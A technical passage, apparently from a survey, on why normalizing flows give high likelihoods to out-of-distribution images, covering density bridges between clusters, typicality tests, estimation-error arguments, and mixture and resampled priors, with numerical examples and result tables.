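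The path theorem applies to the constant-volume version of Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues used when they found high likelihoods for images of house numbers. Between any two photographs in its training set, there is a path along which every image is at least as likely as the less likely of the two. But the theorem gives no reason to expect images of house numbers along that path.

### Lower likelihood when the volume term varies

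Most flows in use can change volume by different amounts at different inputs, so they can lower the density in a gap by stretching across it. In a one-dimensional example, the data form two equal unit-variance clusters at −6 and 6, and the map crosses the gap with slope 100. The prior density near the latent origin is 0.399, so the model's density in the gap is about 0.004, or −5.5 as a logarithm. The log density at the centre of each cluster is about −1.6, so the gap is about 3.9 nats below the peaks, or roughly 50 times less dense. But the true log density at the midpoint is −18.9, so the model's value there is more than 13 nats too high. Whether the likelihood in the gap counts as "high" therefore depends on whether it is compared with the peaks or with the true density.

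When there are many coordinates, the Lipschitz constant does not determine the density of a bridge in the same way, because the density also depends on how the map stretches or squeezes space across the bridge. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, squeezing the bridge by only 1% in each of the 3,072 coordinates raises its log density by about 31 nats, and expanding it by 1% lowers the log density by about as much. A hundredfold stretch in one direction lowers it by only 4.6 nats. A bridge between clusters of photographs could therefore have a far higher or far lower density than the photographs, and a bound on its probability is not enough to determine which.

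Schölkopf, Stimper and Hernández-Lobato (2022), in *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows*, fitted a RealNVP with eight coupling layers and a Gaussian prior to a distribution in the plane with several modes. The trained model covered the modes but connected them by what they call a "density filament". A visible bridge can therefore remain even in a flow with a variable volume term, such as RealNVP.

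### Why training tolerates a bridge

Training by maximum likelihood could, in principle, remove a bridge by making the map steeper. The incentive is small. Suppose that a model puts a share g of its probability in the gap and otherwise reproduces the clusters perfectly. Its density inside the clusters is then 1 − g times the true density, so each data point loses

−log(1 − g) nats

At D = 10, the minimum loss is 0.48 nats at L = 10, 0.041 at L = 100 and 0.004 at L = 1,000. Doubling a flow's Lipschitz constant from 100 to 200 lowers the minimum loss by only about 0.02 nats per data point.

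This loss is too small to show in the usual scores for images. Over 3,072 coordinates, 0.041 nats is about 0.00002 bits per dimension, and papers usually report two or three decimal places. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes a more extreme case, credited to van den Oord and Dambre, in which a model draws 1% of its samples from an excellent distribution and the other 99% from white noise. The model's log-likelihood for any input is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, below that of the excellent distribution alone. For CIFAR-10 images, this is about 0.002 bits per dimension.

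Small experiments are consistent with this calculation. Schölkopf and colleagues also trained 16-layer RealNVPs and compared a Gaussian prior with a mixture of ten Gaussians. The mixture fitted separate modes visibly better, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target fell by only 0.03 in each of two cases, from 1.83 to 1.80 on a distribution with two modes and from 0.090 to 0.060 on a circle of eight Gaussians. Salmona and colleagues trained VAEs on two clusters, and the decoder's Lipschitz constant seemed to grow only logarithmically with training time. A weak incentive to stretch would produce such slow growth, but they did not test that explanation.

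### The test in the plane

In Kamoi and Kobayashi's two-cluster test, the loss is small, but the error in the gap can be large. Their flow had four affine coupling layers and swapped the coordinates after each. The clusters had variance 0.5 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the gap points had variance 0.01 around the midpoint.

With a one-Gaussian prior, the flow's mean log-likelihood on the data was −3.25, only about 0.07 nats below the true density's expected average of −3.18, and some of that difference may be sampling noise. In the gap, its mean was −4.87, about nine nats too high. The reported gap value implies that the flow expanded areas near the midpoint by a factor of at most about 20. Matching the exact density at the midpoint would have required a factor of roughly 150,000 if the midpoint came from the centre of the prior.

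The gap points' log-likelihood was on average 1.6 nats lower than the data's, which is too small a difference for a detector that rejects inputs below a likelihood threshold. Even under the true density, about 7% of data points have a log-likelihood below −4.87, the gap points' mean, so a threshold that keeps 95% of the data would accept a gap point with that score. With the two-component prior, the gap points' mean log-likelihood was −40.11, so they would be easy to reject.

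Kamoi and Kobayashi report that the problem gets worse in ten dimensions. They added eight coordinates in which both clusters were standard Gaussians centred at zero, and kept the gap points close to zero in every coordinate. The flow with a one-Gaussian prior assigned much higher likelihoods to the gap points than to the data.

This can happen without the bridge getting any worse. In each added coordinate, data points are on average half a nat below the peak of the Gaussian, while the gap points are almost exactly at the peak. Eight such coordinates raise the log-likelihood of the gap points relative to the data by about 4 nats, which turns their deficit of 1.6 nats into a lead of about 2.3. The true log density at the midpoint of the gap is likewise 10.6 nats below the data average in two dimensions but only 6.6 nats below in ten. With 14 more such coordinates, the midpoint would have a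 higher likelihood than the average data point even under a perfect model.

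## Typical samples and regions of highest density

Almost no samples from a high-dimensional distribution fall in the region where its density is highest, so the midpoint of a gap between clusters can have higher density than a typical data point.

### The Gaussian shell

The log density of a d-dimensional standard Gaussian is a constant minus half the sum of the squared coordinates. In a random sample each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The log density at a sample is therefore on average d/2 nats lower than at the centre, with a standard deviation of √(d/2) nats. At d = 3,072, the size of a small colour image, the average difference is 1,536 nats and the standard deviation is only about 39.

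The sum of squares is also the squared distance from the centre, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell of radius √d. Density falls steadily with distance, but the volume of a thin layer at distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ⁻¹, and the two effects balance at about √d. At d = 3,072 the radius is 55.4, give or take about 0.7, and the probability that a sample falls within half that distance of the centre is below e⁻⁹⁷⁷. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image, which has the highest density although samples practically never resemble it.

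Information theory has a general definition that picks out this shell. Let H be the entropy of the distribution, the average of −log p(x) over its samples. An input x belongs to the typical set, with tolerance ε, if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For the standard Gaussian, the left-hand side equals half the difference between ‖x‖² and d, so the typical set is a shell whose thickness depends on ε. The original definition averages −log p over a long sequence of independent draws, and the law of large numbers guarantees that nearly every such sequence is typical. This guarantee extends to a single standard Gaussian vector, because its coordinates form such a sequence, but not to a single draw from an arbitrary distribution.

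A bridge can easily go undetected because log density varies so much among ordinary samples. For the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, a log-density threshold that keeps 95% of samples lies 64 nats below their average. If an input on a bridge is ten nats below that average, its density is still higher than that of about 40% of samples.

### One shell or two

In two or more dimensions, the shell of a single Gaussian is hollow but connected. For an equal mixture of two unit Gaussians centred at −m and m on one axis, the typical set consists of a shell of radius √d around each centre. The shells are separate only if m exceeds about √d. At m = 10 and d = 200, the shells still cross midway between the centres, although only about one sample in 10¹⁹ falls within distance 1 of the midway plane. As m increases, the samples form two clearly separate clusters long before the typical set, strictly defined,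 splits in two.

Kamoi and Kobayashi's premise that a model maps the prior's typical set to the data's is only roughly true. A flow preserves probability, so the image of the latent shell holds nearly all of the model's samples, just as the shell holds nearly all of the prior's. But the volume term changes the log density by different amounts at different points, so the image need not be the model's typical set. If both sets hold nearly all of the probability, they can differ only in regions that hold very little, and a bridge can be such a region.

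Suppose two data points in different clusters have latent points on the shell of radius about √d. A path within the shell joins these latent points, and the flow maps it to a continuous path across the gap between the clusters. Every input on that path is about as far from the centre in latent space as an ordinary data point. This confirms Kamoi and Kobayashi's remark that OOD inputs can lie even inside the typical set, but only for the typical set in latent space, which doesn't depend on the flow's volume term.

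### The midpoint between two exact clusters

The same mixture shows how likely the middle of a gap can be when nothing has gone wrong. At the midpoint, both components contribute equally, and each centre is at distance m. A typical sample lies at distance √d from its own centre and gets almost nothing from the other component, so its density is half that of a single Gaussian at that distance. Leaving out a shared constant, the log densities are −m²/2 at the midpoint and −d/2 − log 2 at the sample. The midpoint is therefore more likely by

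(d − m²)/2 + log 2 nats

If two cluster centres are 2m standard deviations apart in d dimensions, with m = 10 and d = 200, the log density at their midpoint is about 51 nats higher than at a typical sample. This gap is five times the standard deviation of a sample's log density. A flow with a two-component prior and an identity map reproduces this distribution exactly, so high density between clusters can arise without topology mismatch or model error. The midpoint has a higher density than a typical sample until m exceeds about √d, which is 14 for d = 200 and 55 for d = 3,072. For d = 3,072, the centres are then 111 standard deviations apart.

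In the gap, only points with unusually little variation in the other 199 coordinates are more likely than a typical sample. The midpoint is zero in all of these coordinates, whereas the data vary in each of them. A point on the midway plane with ordinary variation in those coordinates is on average 49 nats less likely than a sample, so a likelihood threshold easily excludes it. Between these extremes, points on the midway plane about 10 units from the midpoint have the average log density, so they belong to the typical set even though they lie in the gap.

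When the clusters are closer and the dimension is higher, even ordinary gap points are hard to detect. At m = 6 and d = 3,072, their log-likelihood is about 17 nats below that of the average sample, which is less than half a standard deviation. A high likelihood in a gap is therefore evidence of topology mismatch only if it exceeds the true density there, which is unknown for photographs.

A poor fit can also give atypical values high likelihood. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) describes a single Gaussian fitted to data for which the value 0 is highly atypical. The best fit has a mean of about 0, so the model's likelihood is highest near that value. The paper attributes high OOD likelihoods to such misspecification, but they can also occur without it, as in the exact mixture.

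Image models have high-density regions that they rarely or never sample from. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that seeks out high-density images in diffusion models. The sampler produced cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures with much higher likelihoods than the images from ordinary samplers. This happened even when the training set contained no such images.

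### Testing for typicality

If samples have log-likelihoods in a narrow band, an input can be suspicious because its likelihood is too high or too low. Nalisnick and colleagues built a test on this idea for batches of M inputs. They average −log p over the batch and measure how far this average is from H, which they estimate by averaging −log p over the training set. To set the threshold, they draw 50 random batches of size M from 5,000 held-out images and take the distance that 99% of these batches stay below. Averaging over M independent inputs reduces random variation by a factor of √M, so the test can detect smaller shifts with larger batches.

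The table compares this test with one that checks only whether the latent points lie at the right distance from the centre. It gives the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) batches that each test flagged for three Glow models.

| Training set and OOD set | Test | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Log-likelihood | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Latent distance | 9% | 19% | 35% |
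| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | Log-likelihood | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | Latent distance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | Log-likelihood | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | Latent distance | 3% | 15% | 57% |

The log-likelihood test raised false alarms on only 1% to 2% of batches from the training distribution. The latent-distance results suggest that most house numbers lie about as far from the centre of the prior as photographs do. This fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's suggestion that OOD inputs can land in the prior's typical set. It is also expected if the volume term causes the high likelihoods, as the 2018 measurements on Glow indicated. It does not show that the house numbers lie on a bridge, because distance from the centre does not measure direction.

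Larger batches do not help when the average log-likelihoods coincide. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same likelihoods as faces. Over the whole OOD set, the test statistic was even smaller than for held-out faces. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain that the test accounts for the entropy of the training data but not of the incoming data, so very different data can happen to match. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test also flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, even at M = 150.

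The estimate used for H affects what the test measures. The definition uses the model's entropy, which one can estimate from the model's own samples. When Nalisnick and colleagues did this for the Fashion-MNIST Glow, the test flagged none of the batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a set of pictures of letters. When they used training images instead, it flagged all of them. They attribute the difference to the wider spread of the samples' likelihoods. In practice, the test therefore compares the likelihoods of new inputs with those of the training data and does not check whether the inputs belong to the model's typical set.

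### Single inputs

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, scored single images by how far their log-likelihood lay from the median for the training distribution. For a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, this two-sided score raised the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for detecting SVHN images from 0.16 to 0.69. For CelebA faces, it lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.77. Most of the faces were already less likely than the CIFAR-10 images, so flagging very likely images mainly added false alarms.

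Wang and colleagues note that the two-sided score has no general guarantee. The theorems they know of place log densities in a narrow band only for special classes of distribution, which leave out many practical cases. The log densities of photographs do not appear to concentrate as a Gaussian's do. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) describes the distribution of log densities on ImageNet as broad, with sparse, simple scenes at the high end and dense textures in the low tail. A band wide enough to hold most photographs can also hold a great many other images.

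Wang and colleagues' own test checks for structure that the model failed to predict. When PixelCNN++ predicts the pixels of an image from the training distribution, its scaled errors should be uncorrelated, like white noise, but in an unfamiliar image neighbouring errors tend to be correlated. The test reached an AUROC of 0.83 on SVHN and 0.97 on CelebA. However, it did worse than the two-sided score, with 0.62 against 0.93, when TinyImageNet was the training set and SVHN was the OOD set.

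Wang and colleagues take these results as a sign that high OOD likelihoods need not mean a badly calibrated model. The evidence is limited, because the white-noise test requires accurate predictions only of each pixel's mean, and a model can predict means well while getting densities badly wrong. Wang and colleagues also fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10, and its likelihoods gave an AUROC of 0.02 on SVHN, so the failure does not require a deep network. But a Gaussian is a poor model of photographs, so this result doesn't show whether typicality or poor fit caused the failure.

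Another of their experiments used training images generated by a VAE, so the true distribution was known. They produced OOD images by setting half of the VAE's latent coordinates to zero, which moves the latent vector towards the centre of the shell. These images had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples under the VAE itself. PixelCNN++, trained on 80,000 samples from the VAE, reproduced this ordering. An energy-based model, which had seemed less prone to high OOD likelihoods, gave the two groups heavily overlapping likelihoods. In this artificial setting, the high OOD likelihoods were correct, so the energy-based model was less accurate than PixelCNN++.

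Tests in latent space can also accept unusual vectors. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, give the example of the five-dimensional vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0), which a test of distance accepts because its length is exactly right. This vector has the same density as any other of that length, but its whole length comes from a single coordinate, which becomes very rare as the dimension grows. *Bayesian inference* (2024) reports that among 100,000 Gaussian vectors in 30 dimensions, none came close to a coordinate axis.

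Later detectors often keep the idea of typicality but change the statistic. *SCOPED* (2025) applies typicality to single inputs, with a threshold calibrated on data from the training distribution. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a diffusion model to compute a statistic that is close to 1 for typical Gaussian samples. Theory does not determine the statistic's value for other data, but in experiments it was consistent within the training distribution. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) combine typicality and log-likelihood in one score.

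### The case for estimation error

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject typicality as the explanation for the high likelihoods that models assign to images of house numbers. They think it more plausible that the models estimate the density incorrectly.

They argue, in part, that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose that each of 100 independent digits is 1 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise. The most probable sequence is all ones, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 ones. Replacing one sequence that has 75 ones with the all-ones sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, since the all-ones sequence is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as the one it replaced. The typical set's high probability and small size therefore do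 not justify calling the all-ones sequence an outlier.

There is also a proof that no test on single inputs can beat chance against every possible out-of-distribution (OOD) distribution, even with perfect knowledge of the data distribution. Suppose each sample from an isotropic Gaussian in the plane is moved to a point on the diagonal at the same distance from the centre. The moved points all lie on one line, but their log densities have the same distribution as those of the original samples, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can tell the two sets apart.

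Typicality can explain the high likelihoods only if house numbers lie in the support of the photographs' distribution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, under this assumption, no test could separate the two kinds of image without error, and a wrong model could detect out-of-distribution images better than the right one. To demonstrate the second point, they treated a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and trained another Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected CelebA faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an extreme one-dimensional example, in which the best mean for a Gaussian model of the data is 0 but the best mean for detection is minus infinity.

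These conclusions are less damaging than they sound. The unavoidable error is only guaranteed to be greater than zero, and in high dimensions it can be too small to matter. The midpoint of the 200-dimensional mixture lies within the support, but a detector built to identify it would almost never flag a real sample. It is also unsurprising that a wrong model can outperform the right one on a task the right one was not trained for.

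Their stronger argument is that no number of samples from the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs would ever include a house number. If so, the two supports are disjoint, the true density of photographs at a house number is zero, and any positive density a model assigns there is an error. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem similarly argue that, if the supports are disjoint, a perfect model would give out-of-distribution data an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. They conclude that poor fit may be part of the problem, because trained models do not do this.

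The error can involve very little probability. Zhang and colleagues imagine a true distribution that is uniform over a million images. A model that moves 1% of its probability to 10,000 other images makes each of those slightly more likely than any real one. Yet the average log-likelihood of real images falls by only 0.01 nats, and only one draw in a hundred is a wrong image. With 100 wrong images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each more likely than any real one. A bridge between clusters would be one example. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the network architecture combined with maximum-likelihood training, and they do not single out the prior.

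On the estimation-error view, the typicality test works because it corrects for a known fault in the model. If a model assigns too high a likelihood to some OOD images, their likelihoods will be unusually far from the training average, whatever the true density is. The results of Nalisnick and colleagues fit this explanation as well as their own, because their test uses only the model's likelihoods, not the true ones. Bomatter and colleagues (2026) still list typicality and estimation error as competing explanations.

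### Densities in other coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to both likelihood thresholds and typicality tests. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information about an input, so with unlimited data it should not affect whether the input counts as an anomaly. But it changes the density by the same volume factor that appears in a flow.

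In the mixture with m = 10 and d = 200, the log density is 51 nats higher at the midpoint than at a typical sample. Replacing the first coordinate with its percentile makes that coordinate uniform and raises the difference to about 100 nats. Doing the same to every other coordinate makes the density the same everywhere, so the difference disappears. A likelihood threshold then cannot rank any inputs, and a typicality test accepts them all, although only the coordinates describing the inputs have changed.

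Le Lan and Dinh prove that such changes can produce almost any ranking of points by density. Stretching a single coordinate by the right amount at each point can give the new density any continuous positive values that stay above some fixed minimum. In two or more dimensions, a change can even swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. This is a problem for tests in a flow's latent space, because fitting the latent distribution to a Gaussian does not determine which images land near the centre and which land on the shell.

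A change of coordinates can change the density in a region but not the region's probability. The fraction of a model's samples that fall in the gap between two clusters is therefore a more reliable measure of a bridge than the density there, although it depends on where the gap is taken to begin and end. The ratio of two densities at the same input is also independent of the coordinates, because the volume factors cancel, but it requires a second distribution.

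Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates cannot move an input into the support of the data. If the true density is zero at an image of a house number, it stays zero, so the image cannot rank above a photograph. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding any amount of Gaussian noise to the photographs makes their density positive everywhere. They advise scepticism about the claim that the supports are disjoint, which Zhang and colleagues call untestable.

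Noise makes the supports overlap, but it does not by itself make house numbers likely. Suppose the root-mean-square difference between a house number and every possible photograph is at least 20 grey levels per colour value, and the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level. In pixel coordinates, the log-density of the house number is then about 600,000 nats lower than that of an average noisy photograph. Its true density could be high only if the distribution of photographs included images much closer to it, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are too few to show whether the distribution includes such images.

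## Giving the prior several components

If a bridge forms because a flow has to stretch one Gaussian over several clusters, an obvious remedy is a mixture prior, a latent prior with several separated components, usually Gaussians. The flow then only has to move and reshape each component, and the gap between two clusters can come from the gap between two components, where the prior density is already very low.

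### Training with assigned components

Kamoi and Kobayashi use a fixed mixture of K equally weighted components, whose positions and shapes do not change in training. Before training, they assign every image to a component, either by its class label or by k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts images into groups around average images. The prior density of an image's latent point z then comes only from the assigned component i, so training a flow maximises

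log pᵢ(z) + volume term

At test time the assignment is unknown, and the likelihood comes from the whole mixture:

log [(p₁(z) + … + p_K(z)) / K] + volume term

For an image close to its own component and far from the others, the two formulas differ by log K, which is 0.69 nats for two components.

The assignment fixes in advance which cluster goes to which component. Without it, the flow must learn the matching during training, which is a combinatorial problem, and Baruah warns that this can make training unstable, particularly in high dimensions. The assignment also gives the flow information that an ordinary flow does not have. Suppose two unit-variance components have their centres at −50 and 50 on the first latent coordinate z₁. The log-likelihood then includes a penalty of (z₁ − 50)²/2 nats for an image assigned to the right-hand component and (z₁ + 50)²/2 nats for one assigned to the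 left-hand component. Training therefore pushes the two groups apart along that coordinate, much as training a classifier would.

### Trousers, sneakers and handwritten digits

Kamoi and Kobayashi trained VAEs and Glow models on two classes of Fashion-MNIST, trousers and sneakers, and tested them on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They compared a standard Gaussian prior with a prior made of two unit-variance Gaussians, centred at ±75 on the first latent coordinate for the VAE and at ±50 for Glow. Both kinds of model gave the digits high likelihoods with the single Gaussian, but much lower likelihoods than the clothing with the two-component prior.

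As a control, they trained models with a single Gaussian on only one of the two classes. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of the digits under each model, so higher numbers mean the digits were less likely.

| Training images | Prior | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers and sneakers | One Gaussian | 1,648 | 1,372 |
| Trousers only | One Gaussian | 1,977 | 1,792 |
| Sneakers only | One Gaussian | 1,578 | 1,595 |
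| Trousers and sneakers | Two Gaussians | 2,822 | 2,680 |

A model trained only on sneakers has no gap between trousers and sneakers. If the density a model places in that gap were the main reason for the digits' high likelihood, leaving out one class should lower that likelihood about as much as the mixture prior does. Assuming the figures are in nats, the mixture lowered the digits' log-likelihood by 1,174 for the VAE and 1,308 for Glow. Leaving out a class lowered it by 420 at most, and the VAE trained only on sneakers gave the digits a slightly higher likelihood than the VAE trained on both classes.

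Kamoi and Kobayashi found this somewhat surprising. They conclude that separating the training data in latent space by itself strongly pushes unfamiliar inputs out of the regions where the prior density is high. In the Glow with two components, the digits' latent points lay away from both components. In the Glow trained only on sneakers, the digits' points overlapped heavily with the sneakers' points, even along the coordinate where the digits' average was furthest from zero.

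The distance between the components could account for most of the effect in Glow. A latent point midway between them is 50 standard deviations from each centre, where the log prior density is 1,250 nats below its peak, close to the 1,308 nats the digits lost. The mixture prior seems largely to detect images that are neither clearly trousers nor clearly sneakers, which is useful but is not good evidence that a bridge caused the original fault. The control is imperfect because a single class can contain smaller clusters. A model with the same two components but randomly assigned images would help separate the effect of the labels from that of the distance.

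Kamoi and Kobayashi also give an approximate calculation that treats each component's images as a Gaussian cloud and the volume term as constant. With one component, a set of images can get a high likelihood just by varying little around the overall mean image, whatever the images look like. With a narrow component for each class, the likelihood depends on the squared distance to the nearest component's mean image, so only images that resemble one of the classes get a high likelihood. In the VAE with two components, the digits were further from the nearest mean image than the clothing was. However, the volume term was not constant in the Glow models of these experiments, and Kamoi and Kobayashi acknowledge that squared distance is not the only important factor.

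The images decoded from the centres of the VAE priors are consistent with this. The centre of a single Gaussian, where its density is highest, decoded to an image unlike the training data, while the centres of two components decoded to images that resembled the corresponding classes.

### How far apart the components have to be

The digits' likelihood depended strongly on the distance between the components, while that of the clothing hardly changed. Gaussian components had to be very far apart to lower the digits' likelihood, because a Gaussian's log density falls only with the square of the distance from its centre. Kamoi and Kobayashi therefore also tried generalized Gaussian components, whose density in one coordinate is proportional to

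exp(−(|z − μ|/α)^β)

An ordinary Gaussian has β = 2. They used β = 4 and set α to about 1.72, which keeps the variance at 1. At a distance t from the centre, the log density is t⁴/8.75 nats below its peak, compared with t²/2 for the Gaussian.

| Distance from the centre | Fall for a Gaussian | Fall for β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 nats | 1.8 nats |
| 5 | 12.5 nats | 71 nats |
| 10 | 50 nats | 1,142 nats |

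The log-density falls by 1,000 nats over a distance of 45 with a Gaussian but less than 10 with β = 4, so the lighter-tailed components can be placed much closer together. If every latent coordinate has these lighter tails, the prior also penalises extreme values in coordinates unrelated to the gap. This penalty may account for some of the improvement at short distances.

The √d threshold, beyond which the midpoint between two unit Gaussians is less likely than a typical sample, gives a rough check on the distances. Glow has one latent coordinate per pixel value, so √d is 28 for Fashion-MNIST, well below the distance of 50 that Kamoi and Kobayashi used. At that distance, the latent midpoint is about 857 nats less likely than a typical latent sample. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, √d is 55, and they used 200. The Fashion-MNIST VAE has 50 latent coordinates, so its threshold is about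 7, and they used 75. The check ignores the volume term, but it suggests that any failures of a mixture prior in these experiments are not caused by components being too close together.

### More classes and photographs

The effect was weaker when Kamoi and Kobayashi next trained on more varied data: four classes of Fashion-MNIST (T-shirts, trousers, sneakers and bags). For the VAE, they placed the four centres at 150 on four different latent axes. This did not work for Glow, so they put its centres at 0, 200, 400 and 600 on a single axis. The mixture priors lowered the likelihood of the digits, but the models still showed the fault, though to a lesser degree.

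Even a single CIFAR-10 class of photographs proved too diverse to serve as one cluster. The aeroplane and deer classes were therefore each divided into four clusters with k-means, and the models were trained on one cluster from each class. The prior's two components were centred at ±100 for the VAE and ±200 for Glow. Both models gave SVHN house numbers lower likelihoods with this prior than with a single Gaussian, but the improvement was small for Glow.

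The latent points of the house-number images lay close to those of the training photographs. A prior cannot assign low density to inputs that the map places near the prior's components, however far apart those components are. Kamoi and Kobayashi suspect that the images within each cluster were still too diverse for Glow, and that dependencies between neighbouring latent coordinates also contributed. They conclude that their method is hard to apply unless the data consist of distant clusters with little variation within each. They used only small subsets of CIFAR-10 because the full dataset would need 40 components at four clusters per class. Researchers have since tried mixture priors on full image sets in flow matching, a newer way of training continuous flows.

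### The number of components

The effect of a mixture prior on the bridges themselves is easier to measure in low dimensions, where the true distribution is known. Baruah fitted RealNVP flows to three equal Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at (−6, 6), (6, 6) and (0, −6), using priors with one, two or three components. A second target had three non-Gaussian clusters in three dimensions. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target and the marginal Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability has to move along each axis to turn the model's distribution into the target's.

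| Target | Components | KL divergence | Marginal Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clusters, 2D | 1 | 0.0358 | 0.135 |
| Gaussian clusters, 2D | 2 | 0.0216 | 0.237 |
| Gaussian clusters, 2D | 3 | 0.0124 | 0.079 |
| Non-Gaussian clusters, 3D | 1 | 0.170 | 1.62 |
| Non-Gaussian clusters, 3D | 2 | 0.072 | 4.42 |
| Non-Gaussian clusters, 3D | 3 | 0.032 | 0.37 |

Three components gave the best results on both targets and left the clusters almost completely separate. Two components improved the KL divergence but made the Wasserstein distance worse. Baruah suggests that one of the two components had to split between two clusters, leaving probability between them that was further from where it belonged than the diffuse tails of a single Gaussian would be.

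Small errors in how much probability each cluster received could also have contributed. Moving just over 1% of the probability from an upper cluster to the lower one adds about 0.1 to the marginal Wasserstein distance in the plane, as much as the observed increase. Sampling noise is also about this large, since two halves of the same reference sample differed by 0.09 to 0.14. In three dimensions the increase was far larger than the noise, so the pattern seems real.

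The final training losses were almost identical for all the priors. A bridge between clusters lowers the likelihood so little that the loss is a poor basis for choosing the number of components.

Jones, Campbell and Liu (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Influential Outlier Detection for Mixed Effects and Multi-Level Models*, propose a way to choose among flows without relying on the loss. They first discard any flow whose latent points fail statistical tests of fit to its prior. They then score each remaining flow by the average squared distance between each data point and its latent point, plus a small penalty for each parameter of the mixture, and choose the flow with the lowest score.

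On 1,000 draws from a distorted one-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, the scores were 4.78 for one component, 2.60 for two and 8.73 for three. The penalties made up less than 0.3 of each score, so nearly all of the difference came from how far the flow had to move the data. The three flows also differed in size and strength of regularisation, so the differences in score may not be due only to the number of components. All three flows passed the tests of fit, so one Gaussian was adequate for these data, though two required less movement.

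A single Gaussian was also adequate in a physics problem that Baruah studied, the distribution of four quantities inferred from measurements of B-meson decay. The distribution has two isolated clusters, the larger holding 81.1% of the probability. Flows with one Gaussian put 82.4% there, and flows with two trainable components put 81.9%. The other measures of fit were also nearly equal. Baruah suggests that a small secondary cluster is easier to form from one Gaussian than a cluster of equal size. The isoperimetric bound partly supports this, but the minimum probability it requires in the gap is only about a third lower for an 81–19 split than for an equal one. The unequal sizes therefore probably do not fully explain the result.

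### Priors that learn their shape

A designer often does not know how many clusters the data have or whether they contain holes. Schölkopf and colleagues let the prior learn its shape by rejection. The computer draws a point z from a standard Gaussian, and a neural network computes a probability a(z) of accepting it. If the computer rejects the point, it draws again. With π for the Gaussian density and Z for the average acceptance probability, the accepted points have density

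π(z) a(z) / Z

A network that gives low acceptance probabilities along a strip through the Gaussian splits the prior into two parts, and one that gives them around the centre turns it into a ring. To keep sampling from running indefinitely, the method always accepts the T-th point if it has rejected all the earlier ones, with T = 100 in most experiments. The prior therefore keeps a fraction (1 − Z)^(T−1) of the original Gaussian, where Z is the average acceptance probability. With T = 100, this fraction is negligible if Z is 50%, but about 0.6% if Z is 5%.

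With this resampled prior, the model fitted two-dimensional data without visible bridges, whether the data formed two moons, a circle of eight Gaussians or a pair of rings. With a single Gaussian prior, the fitted rings did not close. A mixture of ten Gaussians still could not represent the rings properly, and it lowered the KL divergence of a RealNVP only from 10.7 to 10.6, while the resampled prior lowered it to 10.4.

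The main drawback is that Z has to be estimated by averaging a(z) over random draws, and the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the dimension. For images, Schölkopf and colleagues therefore divided the latent space into blocks of fewer than 100 coordinates and resampled each block separately. In Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, the gain was at most 0.007 bits per dimension, or about 15 nats per image, and it almost vanished in the largest model. Training took 5% to 15% longer.

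They also fitted the distribution of shapes that a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, takes as it moves, using 60 coordinates. The table gives the average log-likelihood on test data (higher is better) and the mean KL divergence over the 60 individual coordinates (lower is better).

| Prior | Layers | Log-likelihood | Mean KL divergence (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 16 | 180.96 | 1.76 |
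| Ten Gaussians | 16 | 181.06 | 8.23 |
| One Gaussian | 19 | 181.09 | 1.35 |
| Resampled | 16 | 181.18 | 1.12 |

Here the ten-component mixture did worse than a single Gaussian on the individual coordinates, although its log-likelihood was slightly higher. Schölkopf and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, which persisted however they initialised the components. The flow with three extra layers, 19 in total, has about as many parameters as the one with the resampled prior and achieved nearly two thirds of its improvement in KL divergence. The resampled prior also made training 49% slower and sampling four times slower.

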